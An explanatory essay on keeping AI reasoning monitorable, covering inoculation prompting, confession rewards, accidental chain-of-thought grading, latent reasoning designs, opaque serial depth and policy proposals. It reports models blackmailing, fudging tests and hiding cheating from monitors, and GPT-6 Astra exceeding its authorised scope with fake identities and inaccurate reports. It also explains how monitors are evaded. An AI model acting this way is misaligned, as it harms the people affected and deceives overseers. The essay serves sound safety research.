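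The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant turned down very similar temptations. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to think about its ethical obligations, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant did the right thing in both sets of transcripts, but in the second it usually explained why. Training on this second set reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

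In a third dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. About 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the temptation transcripts. The crucial step was to give Claude the relevant part of the constitution and have it rewrite each response. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

Training on the advice conversations also led to better results on a broader automated audit, which matters more than the savings. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on temptations like those in the test, reached a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

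In other experiments, the team trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. A large, carefully made set of this material reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. However, the models had not fully adopted the character, since they gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe.

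The experiments with reasons do not train the chain of thought, which the researchers switched off in all of those datasets. The reasons are explanations that the assistant writes to the user. The method therefore follows the rule, but the researchers do not claim that it would stop a model from learning to cheat in training tasks that reward cheating. Teaching the reasons is a promising idea for the fudged test, but it still needs to be tried.

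### Permission to cheat, but only in training

Inoculation prompting addresses reward hacking more directly. During training, the developer tells the model that the exercise calls for cheating, then removes that instruction before release. In the coding example, the training prompt might say that the only goal is to make the tests pass. The model may still learn to cheat on tests, but because it was following instructions, it has less reason to learn that it is the sort of system that deceives the people it works for.

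Two papers introduced the method in October 2025 under the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. The paper subtitled *Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment* suggests choosing an instruction that strongly brings out the unwanted behaviour before training, because such instructions tend to protect better against it afterwards. The correlation between these two effects ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 across four settings. However, three instructions that produced a lot of flattery before training did little to prevent it afterwards, and instructions that produced no extra flattery didn't prevent it at all.

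*Shallow Beliefs* confirmed that inoculation prompting reduces the wider misalignment that follows from reward hacking. It also tested whether training the model on synthetic documents would give the same protection. The model appeared to believe the documents, but reward hacking still made it misaligned. This result may be compatible with Anthropic's success in teaching the constitution through documents, despite the apparent conflict. *Shallow Beliefs* found that documents could steer what a model learned when they created a new association, but not when they had to override an old one, and Kutasov and colleagues regard the constitution as new knowledge.

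The main doubt about inoculation is whether it removes a behaviour or attaches it to a trigger. In the paper subtitled *Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time*, researchers trained models on insecure code with a prompt that described the assistant as malicious. The models behaved well under ordinary prompts, but the prompt "You are evil" easily brought the bad behaviour back, and "You write secure code" also did so to some degree.

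*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) evaluates a variant of the method that uses an invented word to mark the training environment. On one set of tests, the misalignment score was 0.21 with an ordinary prompt. It rose to 0.51 when the prompt mentioned quarantine, 0.43 for simulation and 0.38 for sandbox, the usual term for an isolated computing environment. Even prompts that negated the original instruction often brought the behaviour back. The sandbox result is a practical concern because developers commonly run agents in sandboxes. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that several common fixes can hide misalignment until triggers like these appear.

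Developers can search for the prompts that revive a behaviour after inoculation. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that a prompt revives the behaviour more strongly when it puts the network into an internal state similar to its state during training. Similarity of internal state predicted the revival better than similarity of wording or meaning. The finding is only a correlation, and it comes from two behaviours in small models from a single family, but it suggests a way to search for dangerous prompts that no human would think to try. Until such searches are reliable, closing the loophole is a better option than inoculation, which is still better than letting reward hacking spread.

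### Rewarding an honest confession

OpenAI has also worked on rewarding models for confessing. After the model finishes a task, it writes a separate report on whether it did what the user asked and whether it took any shortcuts. A grader scores this report only for honesty, and an admission, for example that the model fudged a test, does not reduce the reward for the task. Penalising the thought of fudging the test would have taught the model to keep quiet about it.

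Confessions leave the chain of thought ungraded and give a monitor another text to read. But the grader can reward honesty only where it can verify what happened, so the method is weakest for the well-hidden cheating that developers most want to detect. Because a confession comes after the act, it can help developers correct a fudged test but can't prevent a model from deleting a database. It may also reveal less than the reasoning behind it, as OpenAI found with its follow-up question about sketchy behaviour.

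### Good conduct outside the test

A model can do the right thing for the wrong reason, and training based only on conduct will reward it anyway. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run right instead of learning to seek the coin. A language model that behaves well only where it might be graded would have made the same kind of mistake.

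The UK AI Security Institute's test of GPT-6 Astra shows how far conduct can vary between settings. The institute removed some of Astra's safeguards and gave it simulated cybersecurity jobs to see whether it would attack unauthorised targets. According to the newspaper Financial Express, Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that others depend on) in 29.2% of runs. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did in a smaller set of runs. Astra sometimes invented fake identities and approached simulated developers to get its code accepted.

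OpenAI's own test of the same trait ranked the two models in the opposite order. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket, quotes OpenAI as saying that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. The two tests probably differ in many ways, and Astra may well behave better in the situations OpenAI examined. Still, a buyer who saw only OpenAI's result would have expected the wrong result from the institute's test.

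When the institute told Astra that anything not specifically listed was out of scope, full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (about 8%). Developers and users should write clear instructions like this, since doing so takes almost no effort. But the instructions don't change the model itself, and they didn't prevent every attack. The institute warns that Astra sometimes recognised that it was in a simulation, which may have affected its behaviour.

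Astra often acknowledged the limits of the job in its reasoning before it exceeded them, which largely rules out the possibility that it had misunderstood its instructions. If OpenAI had punished such remarks in training, the institute might have seen the same attacks and concluded that Astra was confused.

OpenAI may soon face this choice. Financial Express, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the company dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and accurately reporting what it had done. OpenAI plans more reinforcement learning. A grader that reads the model's reasoning would probably find more of the deception, but its scores would then train the model to leave the deception out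 of its reasoning.

More training does not reliably help even when nobody grades the reasoning. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning can amplify behaviour that depends on whether the model is overseen, even when no training demonstrates or rewards scheming. Both before and after training, the models showed almost no awareness of being tested, so test awareness is unlikely to explain the result. However, the experiment relies on a mild conflict between the training goal and the model's existing preferences, and it is unclear how often such conflicts arise in commercial training.

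The best response is to test a model in situations unlike those it trained on, and to keep inventing new ones. After models did better on the original blackmail tests, researchers writing on Anthropic's alignment blog tested agents in a broad range of simulated workplaces and found them altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. Such results give developers new failures to measure, but testing can cover only some of the situations a model will meet in use.

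### Pressure that reaches the reasoning anyway

Training can change a model's chain of thought even if graders never see it. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls this "feedback spillover" and describes two ways it can happen. Suppose graders see only the final answer and penalise any mention of cheating there. Reasoning that mentions cheating tends to lead to answers that mention it, so penalising those answers also makes that kind of reasoning less likely. Habits learned in the answers can also carry over to the reasoning because the same weights produce both. Either way, the model may stop mentioning cheating in its reasoning while still doing it.

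Harmless-looking training can have a similar effect. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) reports that models volunteered less in their chains of thought after training on mathematical reasoning rewritten in the style of a persona, though nothing in the data concerned concealment or monitors. Side tasks that needed a lot of reasoning remained easier to monitor. The training therefore reduced the models' tendency to disclose their reasoning more than it reduced their need to write it out, which fits the distinction that Korbak and colleagues drew in 2025. Anwar and colleagues saw concealment appear in training that put no pressure on the reasoning. Astra's less revealing reasoning may be another case, since OpenAI doubts that direct pressure explains it.

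Spillover also complicates the methods that teach reasons. A model that has learned to write admirable explanations to users may start to write admirable reasoning whether or not it acts on that reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues ran their experiments with the chain of thought switched off, so the results can't settle whether this happens. The worry is greatest for models that treat reasoning and answers alike. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models disclose much less in their reasoning than OpenAI's do, largely because Anthropic's don't distinguish strongly between reasoning and answer.

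Directly grading the reasoning can still do harm. But a developer's statement that it never graded the reasoning is weak evidence that the reasoning is informative, so the developer still has to measure monitorability after training.

### Grading by accident

Developers have also broken the rule unintentionally. Redwood Research reports that a technical error exposed chains of thought to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes for Opus 4.6, concentrated near the end of training. Anthropic also exposed the reasoning of an earlier model, Opus 4, because it had no clear policy on whether to do so.

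The post praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. In May 2026, OpenAI then disclosed that some of its graders had also seen reasoning they should not have. It found these cases by building a detection system and running it over past training. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts in the relevant training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

OpenAI concluded that the exposure probably did little harm. The graders' access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on their scores, and OpenAI's monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, the company repeated the training and again found no change in the monitorability score. It also ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on reasoning, all but one of them on more samples than the accident had affected.

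Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agrees. The reviewer writes that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the disclosure had caused him. His remaining concern is that training could suppress rare but important statements. If a model mentioned a wish for power in one of every thousand affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those, the model could learn over a very large training run to stop mentioning it while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. An average monitorability score would not detect the change. The reviewer puts the chance that the training suppressed such concerning statements at perhaps 3%. Even then, he thinks a monitor would probably still catch the model when it tried to do damage, and the developer would mainly lose early evidence of the model's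 goals.

Readers have to trust some of OpenAI's claims. The amount of reinforcement learning is a commercial secret. The reviewer thinks that even the small share of it that was affected may exceed the amount of training in almost all published research on how quickly monitorability degrades.

The errors would have taken little effort to find. Redwood Research suggests having someone check exactly what the grader receives in 100 random samples. With 8% of episodes affected, the chance that none of the 100 samples would contain the problem is about 1 in 4,000 (0.92 to the power of 100). The same check would catch an error affecting 0.01% of episodes only about 1% of the time. An automated test can catch these rarer errors by altering the chain of thought in many recorded attempts, leaving everything else the same, and checking whether the reward changes. Redwood Research estimates that a fairly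 reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build.

That is a small burden for a company that relies on reading its models' reasoning. Redwood Research acknowledges that Anthropic was not doing so much at the time. Anthropic's risk report for Mythos Preview put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models". The errors are more worrying as a sign of how easily a safety rule can fail when many teams build training environments and nobody is responsible for checking them all.

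### Reasoning that users should not see

If nobody penalises a model's reasoning, it may contain insults, dangerous instructions or private information that the final answer leaves out. A company that shows this reasoning to customers may face pressure to clean it up through training, which would break the rule against penalising reasoning. Training can also penalise reasoning indirectly. Korbak and colleagues point out that if the people who rate a model's answers can see its reasoning, their ratings will partly reflect it, and a grader trained on those ratings may pass on the raters' preferences without ever seeing the reasoning.

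Developers usually keep the raw reasoning text inside the company and give users a summary or nothing. A separate filter or summarising model can then remove harmful material without changing how the first model reasons. But outsiders can no longer check the reasoning themselves, and the UK institute has already found summaries missing where it needed them. Developers can reduce this problem by giving vetted evaluators the raw text under confidentiality. Training the reasoning to be fit for publication would be a worse option, because it would make the text less informative for everyone.

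### Training reasoning to be more informative

Korbak and colleagues warn that an unconditional commitment not to train a model's reasoning might rule out useful safety methods. The most developed proposal for such training comes from Anwar and colleagues in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They reward reasoning for being informative about what the model goes on to do, and they score it without using a monitor or a list of bad behaviours.

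The reward compares how likely an output is after its own chain of thought with how likely it is, on average, after all the chains of thought that the model wrote for the same prompt:

reward = log (probability after its own reasoning ÷ average probability after all the reasoning)

The researchers also divide the reward by the length of the output. Suppose a model writes four chains of thought, and in one of them it says that it will fudge the test. The fudged code has a probability of 0.8 after that chain of thought and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after the others, for an average of 0.3. Before dividing by length, the reward is log(0.8 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.98. If all four chains of thought were vague enough to fit any outcome, the probabilities would be equal and the reward would be zero. The model is therefore rewarded for saying that it will fudge the test before doing so, and also for honest reasoning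 that leads clearly to an honest fix.

A model could cheat here too, by inventing a private code in which an innocent phrase means that cheating will follow. To discourage this, the researchers penalise the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain of thought, so its words have to keep roughly their earlier meaning. They tried the method on the model that had learned to hide its cheating.

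| Version of the model | Cheats | Solves the task honestly | Cheating runs flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to evade the monitor | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Informativeness reward only | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward plus penalty on private codes | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

The full method cut undetected cheats from about 85 per 100 runs to about 17. Most of this improvement came from the model cheating less. The researchers had allowed for this, because a model can become easier to monitor either by admitting what it does or by switching to behaviour it can describe openly. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheats. For the model that had learned to shorten its reasoning, the method recovered about 56% of the lost monitorability on science questions and kept about 80% of the reduction in length.

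This training grades the reasoning but gives the model no reason to hide bad intentions from a particular monitor, so it avoids the mechanism that Baker and colleagues found. It may also repair damage from other sources, including spillover, and a flat ban on training the reasoning would rule it out. But a flat ban is easy to check, because an auditor only has to establish whether a grader saw the text. If developers are allowed to train reasoning for approved purposes, somebody has to judge whether each purpose is safe.

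The evidence so far supports keeping the ban on rewarding or penalising the content of a model's reasoning, and treating rewards for informativeness as an experiment. Most of the results come from models that researchers had deliberately damaged, none of which had Astra's abilities. Anwar and colleagues accept that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to produce reasoning that looks open while keeping the ability to conceal. On one set of questions, they found no meaningful increase in the model's control over its reasoning. A developer who wanted to use the method on a frontier model would need to repeat that check much more widely, in long tasks and with the model instructed to evade the monitor.

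## Keeping reasoning readable by design

Leaving a model's reasoning ungraded does little good if the model no longer writes its reasoning down. Whether it has to depends largely on its architecture, the arrangement of the network's layers and what passes between them. Developers choose the architecture before training starts and would have to train a new model to change it, so a move away from readable reasoning is expensive to reverse.

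### How reasoning can leave the text

Frontier transformers probably have around 100 layers. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*, an essay for general readers, describes what passes from one layer to the next as a vector, a list of thousands of numbers that researchers don't know how to read. At the top layer, the model reduces this vector to a single token, which holds far less information. This step makes the reasoning readable, but it is also a bottleneck, so developers have a reason to look for a way around it.

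A looped transformer, also described as having recurrent depth, can do more reasoning before it writes a token by sending the vector from a later layer back to an earlier one and running the same layers again. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that a model that runs 100 layers twice might reason nearly as well as a model with 200 layers, but it needs less memory and so costs less to run. The model still writes a token after the last loop, so the number of loops limits how much reasoning it can do without producing text that people can read.

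A latent chain of thought removes that limit. In COCONUT, a method Hao and colleagues proposed in 2024, the model feeds its final vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. It could do this for hundreds of steps before writing anything. If a model reasoned this way about the fudged test, its decision to cheat would be somewhere in those vectors, and a reviewer would again have to work from the edit to the test file.

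Other designs keep the text but add a second channel for carrying information between steps. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) discusses the full-bandwidth transformer, which can write ordinary tokens while also passing vectors from step to step. Its chain of thought might look normal to a reader even if much of the reasoning happened in the vectors. AI agents could also send each other vectors instead of messages, or store vectors in a shared memory. Latent reasoning, which the press often calls "neuralese", can happen in any of these ways.

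### Measuring what goes unread

These designs differ enormously in how much hidden computation they allow. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes measuring this by opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without a readable intermediate step.

To calculate it, they break the network down into elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Operations that can run at the same time count once, and only operations that must wait for each other add up. They then mark the points that a person can read, such as the tokens, and look for the longest path from one readable point to the next. Since the same function can have many implementations, the formal definition takes the shallowest:

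depth = minimum, over all circuits of reasonable size that compute the function, of the longest path in the circuit

The size limit excludes a shallow but impossibly large table that lists the right output for every possible input. In practice, nobody can find the shallowest circuit for a large network, so published figures are upper bounds.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

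- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight (1 step) and sets negative results to zero (1 step), which makes 2.
- In the second hidden layer, each unit multiplies its four inputs by weights (1), adds the products in pairs (2 rounds) and sets negative results to zero (1), which makes 4.
- The output unit multiplies its four inputs by weights (1) and adds them in pairs (2), which makes 3.

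The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. If a designer runs the second hidden layer three times before the output, the depth becomes 2 + (3 × 4) + 3 = 17, although the network has no more weights. The designer could instead print the output and feed it back in as the next input. Three rounds of this allow 27 steps of computation in a row, more than the looped network's 17, but the opaque depth stays at 9 because a reader sees a number after every 9 steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues want AI systems that do a lot of serial computation in total but hide little of it.

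The same arithmetic works for an invented large model with 100 layers, if passes through a layer stand in for elementary steps.

| Design | What a reader sees | Longest unread stretch, in layer passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | A token after each run through the layers | 100 |
| All layers looped twice | A token after every second run | 200 |
| All layers looped ten times | A token after every tenth run | 1,000 |
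| Latent chain of thought of 1,000 steps | Only the answer | 100,000 |
| Unreadable memory that persists between tasks | Only the answers | No fixed limit |

Looping through a model's layers twice is a small change compared with using a latent chain of thought, but developers can increase the number of loops from one model to the next.

Ordinary scaling increases depth slowly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the depth of Google's open model Gemma 3 at no more than 4,490 elementary steps for the 1-billion-parameter version and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. The larger model has 27 times the parameters, but its upper bound on depth is only about 2.6 times as high. Text length matters even less, since each doubling adds 8 steps to the small model. Sheffield and colleagues also find that depth in open-weight models has grown slowly over recent years and mostly follows the number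 of layers.

A model's calculated depth depends heavily on what counts as readable. A text-diffusion model, for example, writes a rough draft of a whole block of text and revises it over many steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that one such model is only 1.1 times as deep as a similar ordinary model if people can read the intermediate drafts. If they can't, its depth grows roughly in proportion to the number of revisions, which is usually 12 to 16 and at most 48.

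Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research try to settle such cases with a rule about how developers built the model. A step counts as readable if its outputs got their original meaning from pre-training on human-understandable material. Developers must also not have added outputs that were absent from that material, such as vectors or invented symbols, or changed the model so that it treats its words as a code for some other kind of data. Without this last condition, a developer could translate each vector into words and back, and claim that the model reasons in English.

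Developers must also avoid sending training corrections backwards through the step itself. Training can make a model more or less likely to pick a particular word, but it cannot change the word itself. If the step produces a vector instead, training can shift every number in it slightly towards whatever helps the next layer, and the result may not mean anything to a person.

With this rule, a developer can work out the depth before training begins, from the architecture, the training recipe and the planned use. No test of monitorability can give a result that early. However, the measure ignores ordinary post-training. Reinforcement learning might turn a chain of thought into gibberish without changing its depth, so Sheffield and colleagues want developers to report depth alongside direct tests of monitorability. They also see a risk in distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs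 of another. A shallow model might learn a skill from a deep one that it could not have developed alone, such as hiding messages in ordinary text.

### What is known about Astra's design

On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved GPT-6 Astra's performance but would make the model reveal less of its thinking. The technique became known as "recurrent depth" (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*). According to *OpenAI навчила Astra думати інакше*, in which the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна relays The Information's report, the technique has the model process a single request repeatedly, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed similar approaches.

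Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4" and that OpenAI was committed to keeping chains of thought interpretable. The technology news site The Stack reports that OpenAI was confident that architectural changes had not caused Astra's loss of monitorability, which implies that the architecture did change. None of these statements confirms that Astra loops its layers or specifies how many times. Understanding AI treats the looping as established, but the sentence it quotes from Pachocki is only about depth.

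If Pachocki's figure is right, it rules out anything like a latent chain of thought hundreds of steps long. It is compatible with running the layers twice, or with having more layers and no loop. Outsiders can't convert the figure into an absolute number, because OpenAI gave no details of GPT-4's architecture when it released the model in 2023.

Some researchers reacted much more strongly than a factor of two would seem to justify. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt as saying that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, worried about what would happen if developers scaled the technique up. Scaling seems the better reason for concern, because a modest loop that is profitable gives every developer a reason to try a larger one.

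However, the figure is a problem for both sides. Astra is much harder to monitor than its predecessor. If its depth is nearly ordinary, either a small increase in depth matters more than the table suggests, or something other than architecture caused most of the difference.

### What OpenAI found in November 2026

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) examines how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect what a model can do without a chain of thought (no-CoT capability) and its CoT controllability, both of which are easier to measure than monitorability itself. The Russian business outlet Инк reports that the study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

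Better pretraining improves a model's ability to reason without writing out its steps (no-CoT capability). OpenAI measures pretraining by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token of a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Models with lower perplexity reasoned better when they wrote nothing down. This makes it harder to keep reasoning readable through architecture, because the purpose of pretraining is to predict text well. Even if a developer never looped its models' layers, the models could still need less and less written reasoning as pretraining improved.

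Some architectural changes also improved reasoning without a chain of thought. This is consistent with what OpenAI said about Astra in September, since the changes in Astra may have had little effect. But OpenAI had also found that Astra's control over its reasoning rose with what it could do without a chain of thought, so architecture might have contributed indirectly. Comparing two models that differ only in architecture would provide the clearest evidence.

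Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase a model's control over its reasoning. OpenAI had already seen this control rise during Astra's reinforcement learning. Model-generated text may be the easiest of the four factors to manage, because a developer can record where its training data came from and compare models trained with and without such text.

OpenAI concludes that models "will become harder to monitor through their CoT" as the company scales towards more intelligent systems, even though its safety overview for Astra called preserving monitorability a core goal of its research. It calls both measures imperfect proxies, and Инк mentions a result that shows why. In some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading a monitor. The next model gave OpenAI's forecast some support. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi,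 quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

Design can therefore slow the loss of readable reasoning but probably can't prevent it. Slowing it is still quite valuable, because a latent chain of thought could remove in one model generation the readability that better pretraining would gradually reduce over several.

### The monitorability tax and when restraint holds

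In a September 2025 paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney and colleagues anticipated that models which don't reason in human language might match the performance of readable ones at lower cost. This difference in cost would be part of the monitorability tax. They argue that the kind of coordination developers need depends on the size of the tax relative to the benefit to society.

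OpenAI found in earlier research that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger model with a short one. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power for the same result, which is an example of the tax. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large model solves a problem in 500 tokens, while a small model costs a third as much per token but needs 3,000 tokens. The small model then costs twice as much per problem. A company might accept that extra cost for work on its own security systems but refuse it for a chatbot with millions of users.

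Nobody knows how much efficiency developers would give up by keeping reasoning readable instead of using a mature latent-reasoning design. In the paper's informal survey of technical AI safety researchers, the median guess was that latent reasoning would be ten times as efficient as readable reasoning by the time AI matches human abilities in general. The answers varied hugely, so the figure is mainly evidence that people in the field take the possibility of a large efficiency loss seriously.

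The table below uses invented numbers to show how the size of the tax affects two competing developers, A and B. Each developer gets 10 points if both keep their reasoning readable. Each time a developer switches to an opaque design, both lose 3 points because a serious accident becomes more likely. A developer that switches alone also takes business from the other. It gains 1 point and the other loses 1 when the tax is small, it gains 2 and the other loses 5 when the tax is medium, and it gains 5 and the other loses 5 when the tax is large. In each cell, A's result comes first.

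| Monitorability tax | Both stay readable | Only A switches | Both switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10, 10 | 8, 6 | 4, 4 |
| Medium | 10, 10 | 9, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Large | 10, 10 | 12, 2 | 4, 4 |

When the tax is small, A does better by staying readable whatever B does. A gets 10 instead of 8 if B also stays readable, and 6 instead of 4 if B switches. The developers therefore don't need an agreement to stay readable, as long as they understand the risk correctly.

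With a medium tax, A should stay if it expects B to stay (10 against 9) but switch if it expects B to switch (4 against 2). Restraint can last for years and then collapse because of a rumour. A voluntary agreement could work here, provided each developer can check what the other is doing. Secrecy like that around Astra's architecture would undermine such an agreement.

With a large tax, A gains by switching whatever B does (12 points against 10 if B stays readable, and 4 against 2 if B switches). B faces the same choice, so both switch and get 4 points each, though both would have preferred 10. Promising to stay readable wouldn't prevent this, because each would still gain by breaking the promise, but a penalty could. If a government imposed a 3-point fine for switching, A would get 9 points by switching when B stays readable and 1 when B switches. Staying readable, which gives A 10 and 2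 points, would again be the better choice in both cases.

The penalty has to reach both developers. If B works in a country without the penalty, it can switch away from readable reasoning and collect 12 points, while A keeps its reasoning readable and gets 2. Delaney and colleagues therefore consider international agreements as well as domestic policy. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, also calls for international coordination and stronger safeguards. Until such an agreement exists, a government that acts alone may do better with measures that put its developers at little disadvantage, such as disclosure, than with a flat ban.

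Voluntary restraint also fails if the developers disagree about the danger. Suppose A believes each switch lowers its payoff by 1 point instead of 3. In the medium case, it would expect 11 points from switching alone, so it would switch even if it trusted B completely. Judging by their public statements, Greenblatt and Pachocki disagree at least this much about how dangerous the technique in Astra is. Better measurements of how a design affects monitorability would therefore help developers coordinate, even before anyone negotiates.

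### From a preference to a burden of proof

The Frontier Model Forum's January 2026 brief takes the lightest approach. It favors architectures that need a chain of thought until methods for reading a model's internals provide similar insight. In the meantime, it advises developers to treat the harm to monitoring as "a significant con" of a latent-reasoning design. It gives the example of a developer that forgoes an algorithm that would make its model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible.

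That case is easy, but the brief does not address an algorithm that would make a model much cheaper and its reasoning somewhat harder to follow, which is closer to what critics fear about looping. The preference holds only "all else equal", so a developer can always reply that all else was not equal. Still, a shared norm makes it easier for a company's staff to object to a design, and adopting it takes almost no effort.

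Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published nine days after the reports about Astra, is a three-part plan to make developers show what they are doing.

Companies would report how far their architectures allow latent reasoning or communication. The suggested measure is opaque serial depth. The reports would cover every general-purpose model inside the company that is at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. This includes research prototypes, because a company can drop a design more easily before it has built a product on it.

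Companies would also publish evidence of how well these models can be monitored, perhaps every six months, and give outside experts the unredacted results. Redwood Research sketches stress tests in which a model has an ordinary main task and a harmful side task that it must complete without alerting a monitor. The testers first tell the model to evade the monitor, then search for a prompt that helps it do so, and finally train it to do so. The training guards against a model that deliberately fails to evade the monitor in order to look easier to monitor than it is.

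Finally, companies would publish a policy on which architectures they consider risky, what evidence would show that one is safe to use, and how they trade performance against monitorability. They would also disclose roughly how much computing power and how many researchers they devote to these architectures. This would make it hard for a company that spends a fifth of its research budget on latent reasoning to claim that it has no plans to use latent reasoning.

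Redwood Research suggests another check that needs no access to the design. An index of capabilities combines many benchmarks into one score, which testers can calculate with and without the chain of thought. Suppose past models gained about 5 points without the chain of thought for every 10 they gained overall. If a new design gains 12 points without it for the same 10 overall, the model probably does much more of its reasoning outside the text. This check would also detect causes that measuring depth misses, such as better pretraining, but only after the company has trained the model.

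Companies may object to this reporting because their architectures are among their most valuable secrets. Redwood Research accepts that companies would have to share some intellectual property, but its proposal keeps the amount small. A company could report its model's depth as a multiple of an open model's, for example twice that of Gemma 3 27B, which would not reveal whether the depth comes from loops or extra layers. If the company used a simplification that lowered its own figure, it would have to apply the same simplification to the open model. Outside assessors could verify the claim through employee interviews and a whistleblower channel, without seeing the architecture.

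This is a reasonable compromise, but interviews depend on employees' willingness to speak, which has been in some doubt since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October. Publishing the figures could also inform competitors. If one company's depth jumped tenfold and its models then improved, others would guess why and might copy it. With a medium or large tax, publishing the jump could speed up the switch that the reports should discourage, unless the companies have agreed in advance on what happens after a jump.

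In that situation, *The case for reasoning transparency* (Shah and Dragan, September 2026) puts the burden of proof on those who depart from readable reasoning. A burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it usually will be for a new architecture. Suppose a developer has a looped model that is 30% cheaper to run, but the developer's tests can't establish whether monitors would miss more sabotage. Under the Frontier Model Forum's wording, the developer may weigh the known saving against the uncertain harm and go ahead. If the burden of proof is on the developer, it has to wait until it can show that oversight would still work.

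The rule also has a drawback that the softer preference avoids. It may be impossible to prove for any model, even one with an ordinary architecture, that monitors will not miss anything important. A workable version would require the developer to show that oversight of the new design is no worse than oversight of the current one, and would specify in advance which tests count. The stress tests from Redwood Research are a natural candidate. Somebody would have to decide whether the developer had met that standard, and a company with a cheaper model waiting for release is poorly placed to judge its own evidence.

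The proposals differ in tone but complement each other. The preference can apply now, the reports would show whether anyone is acting on it, and the burden of proof would determine how to handle designs flagged in the reports. Coordination between companies and states would keep a developer that follows these rules from losing its market to one that doesn't.

### Costs, false comfort and the case for reading internals

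The most common objection to readable reasoning, that it wastes money, is partly right, but some ways of making models more efficient don't make them more opaque. Mixture-of-experts models save computing power by using only some of their parameters for each token. When Brown-Cohen and colleagues ran their automatic calculator on such a model, with 91 billion parameters of which 11 billion were active, it gave a depth of 4,096, against 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but it suggests that developers can cut costs substantially without hiding any reasoning. Developers should exhaust these savings before turning to loops.

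A more serious worry is that a readable design will give false reassurance. OpenAI could truthfully report that Astra's depth is close to GPT-4's, and a regulator with only that number might wrongly conclude that Astra is as easy to monitor as earlier models. A large rise in depth is a good reason for alarm and should trigger further tests, but no rule should treat a low figure as evidence that a model is safe.

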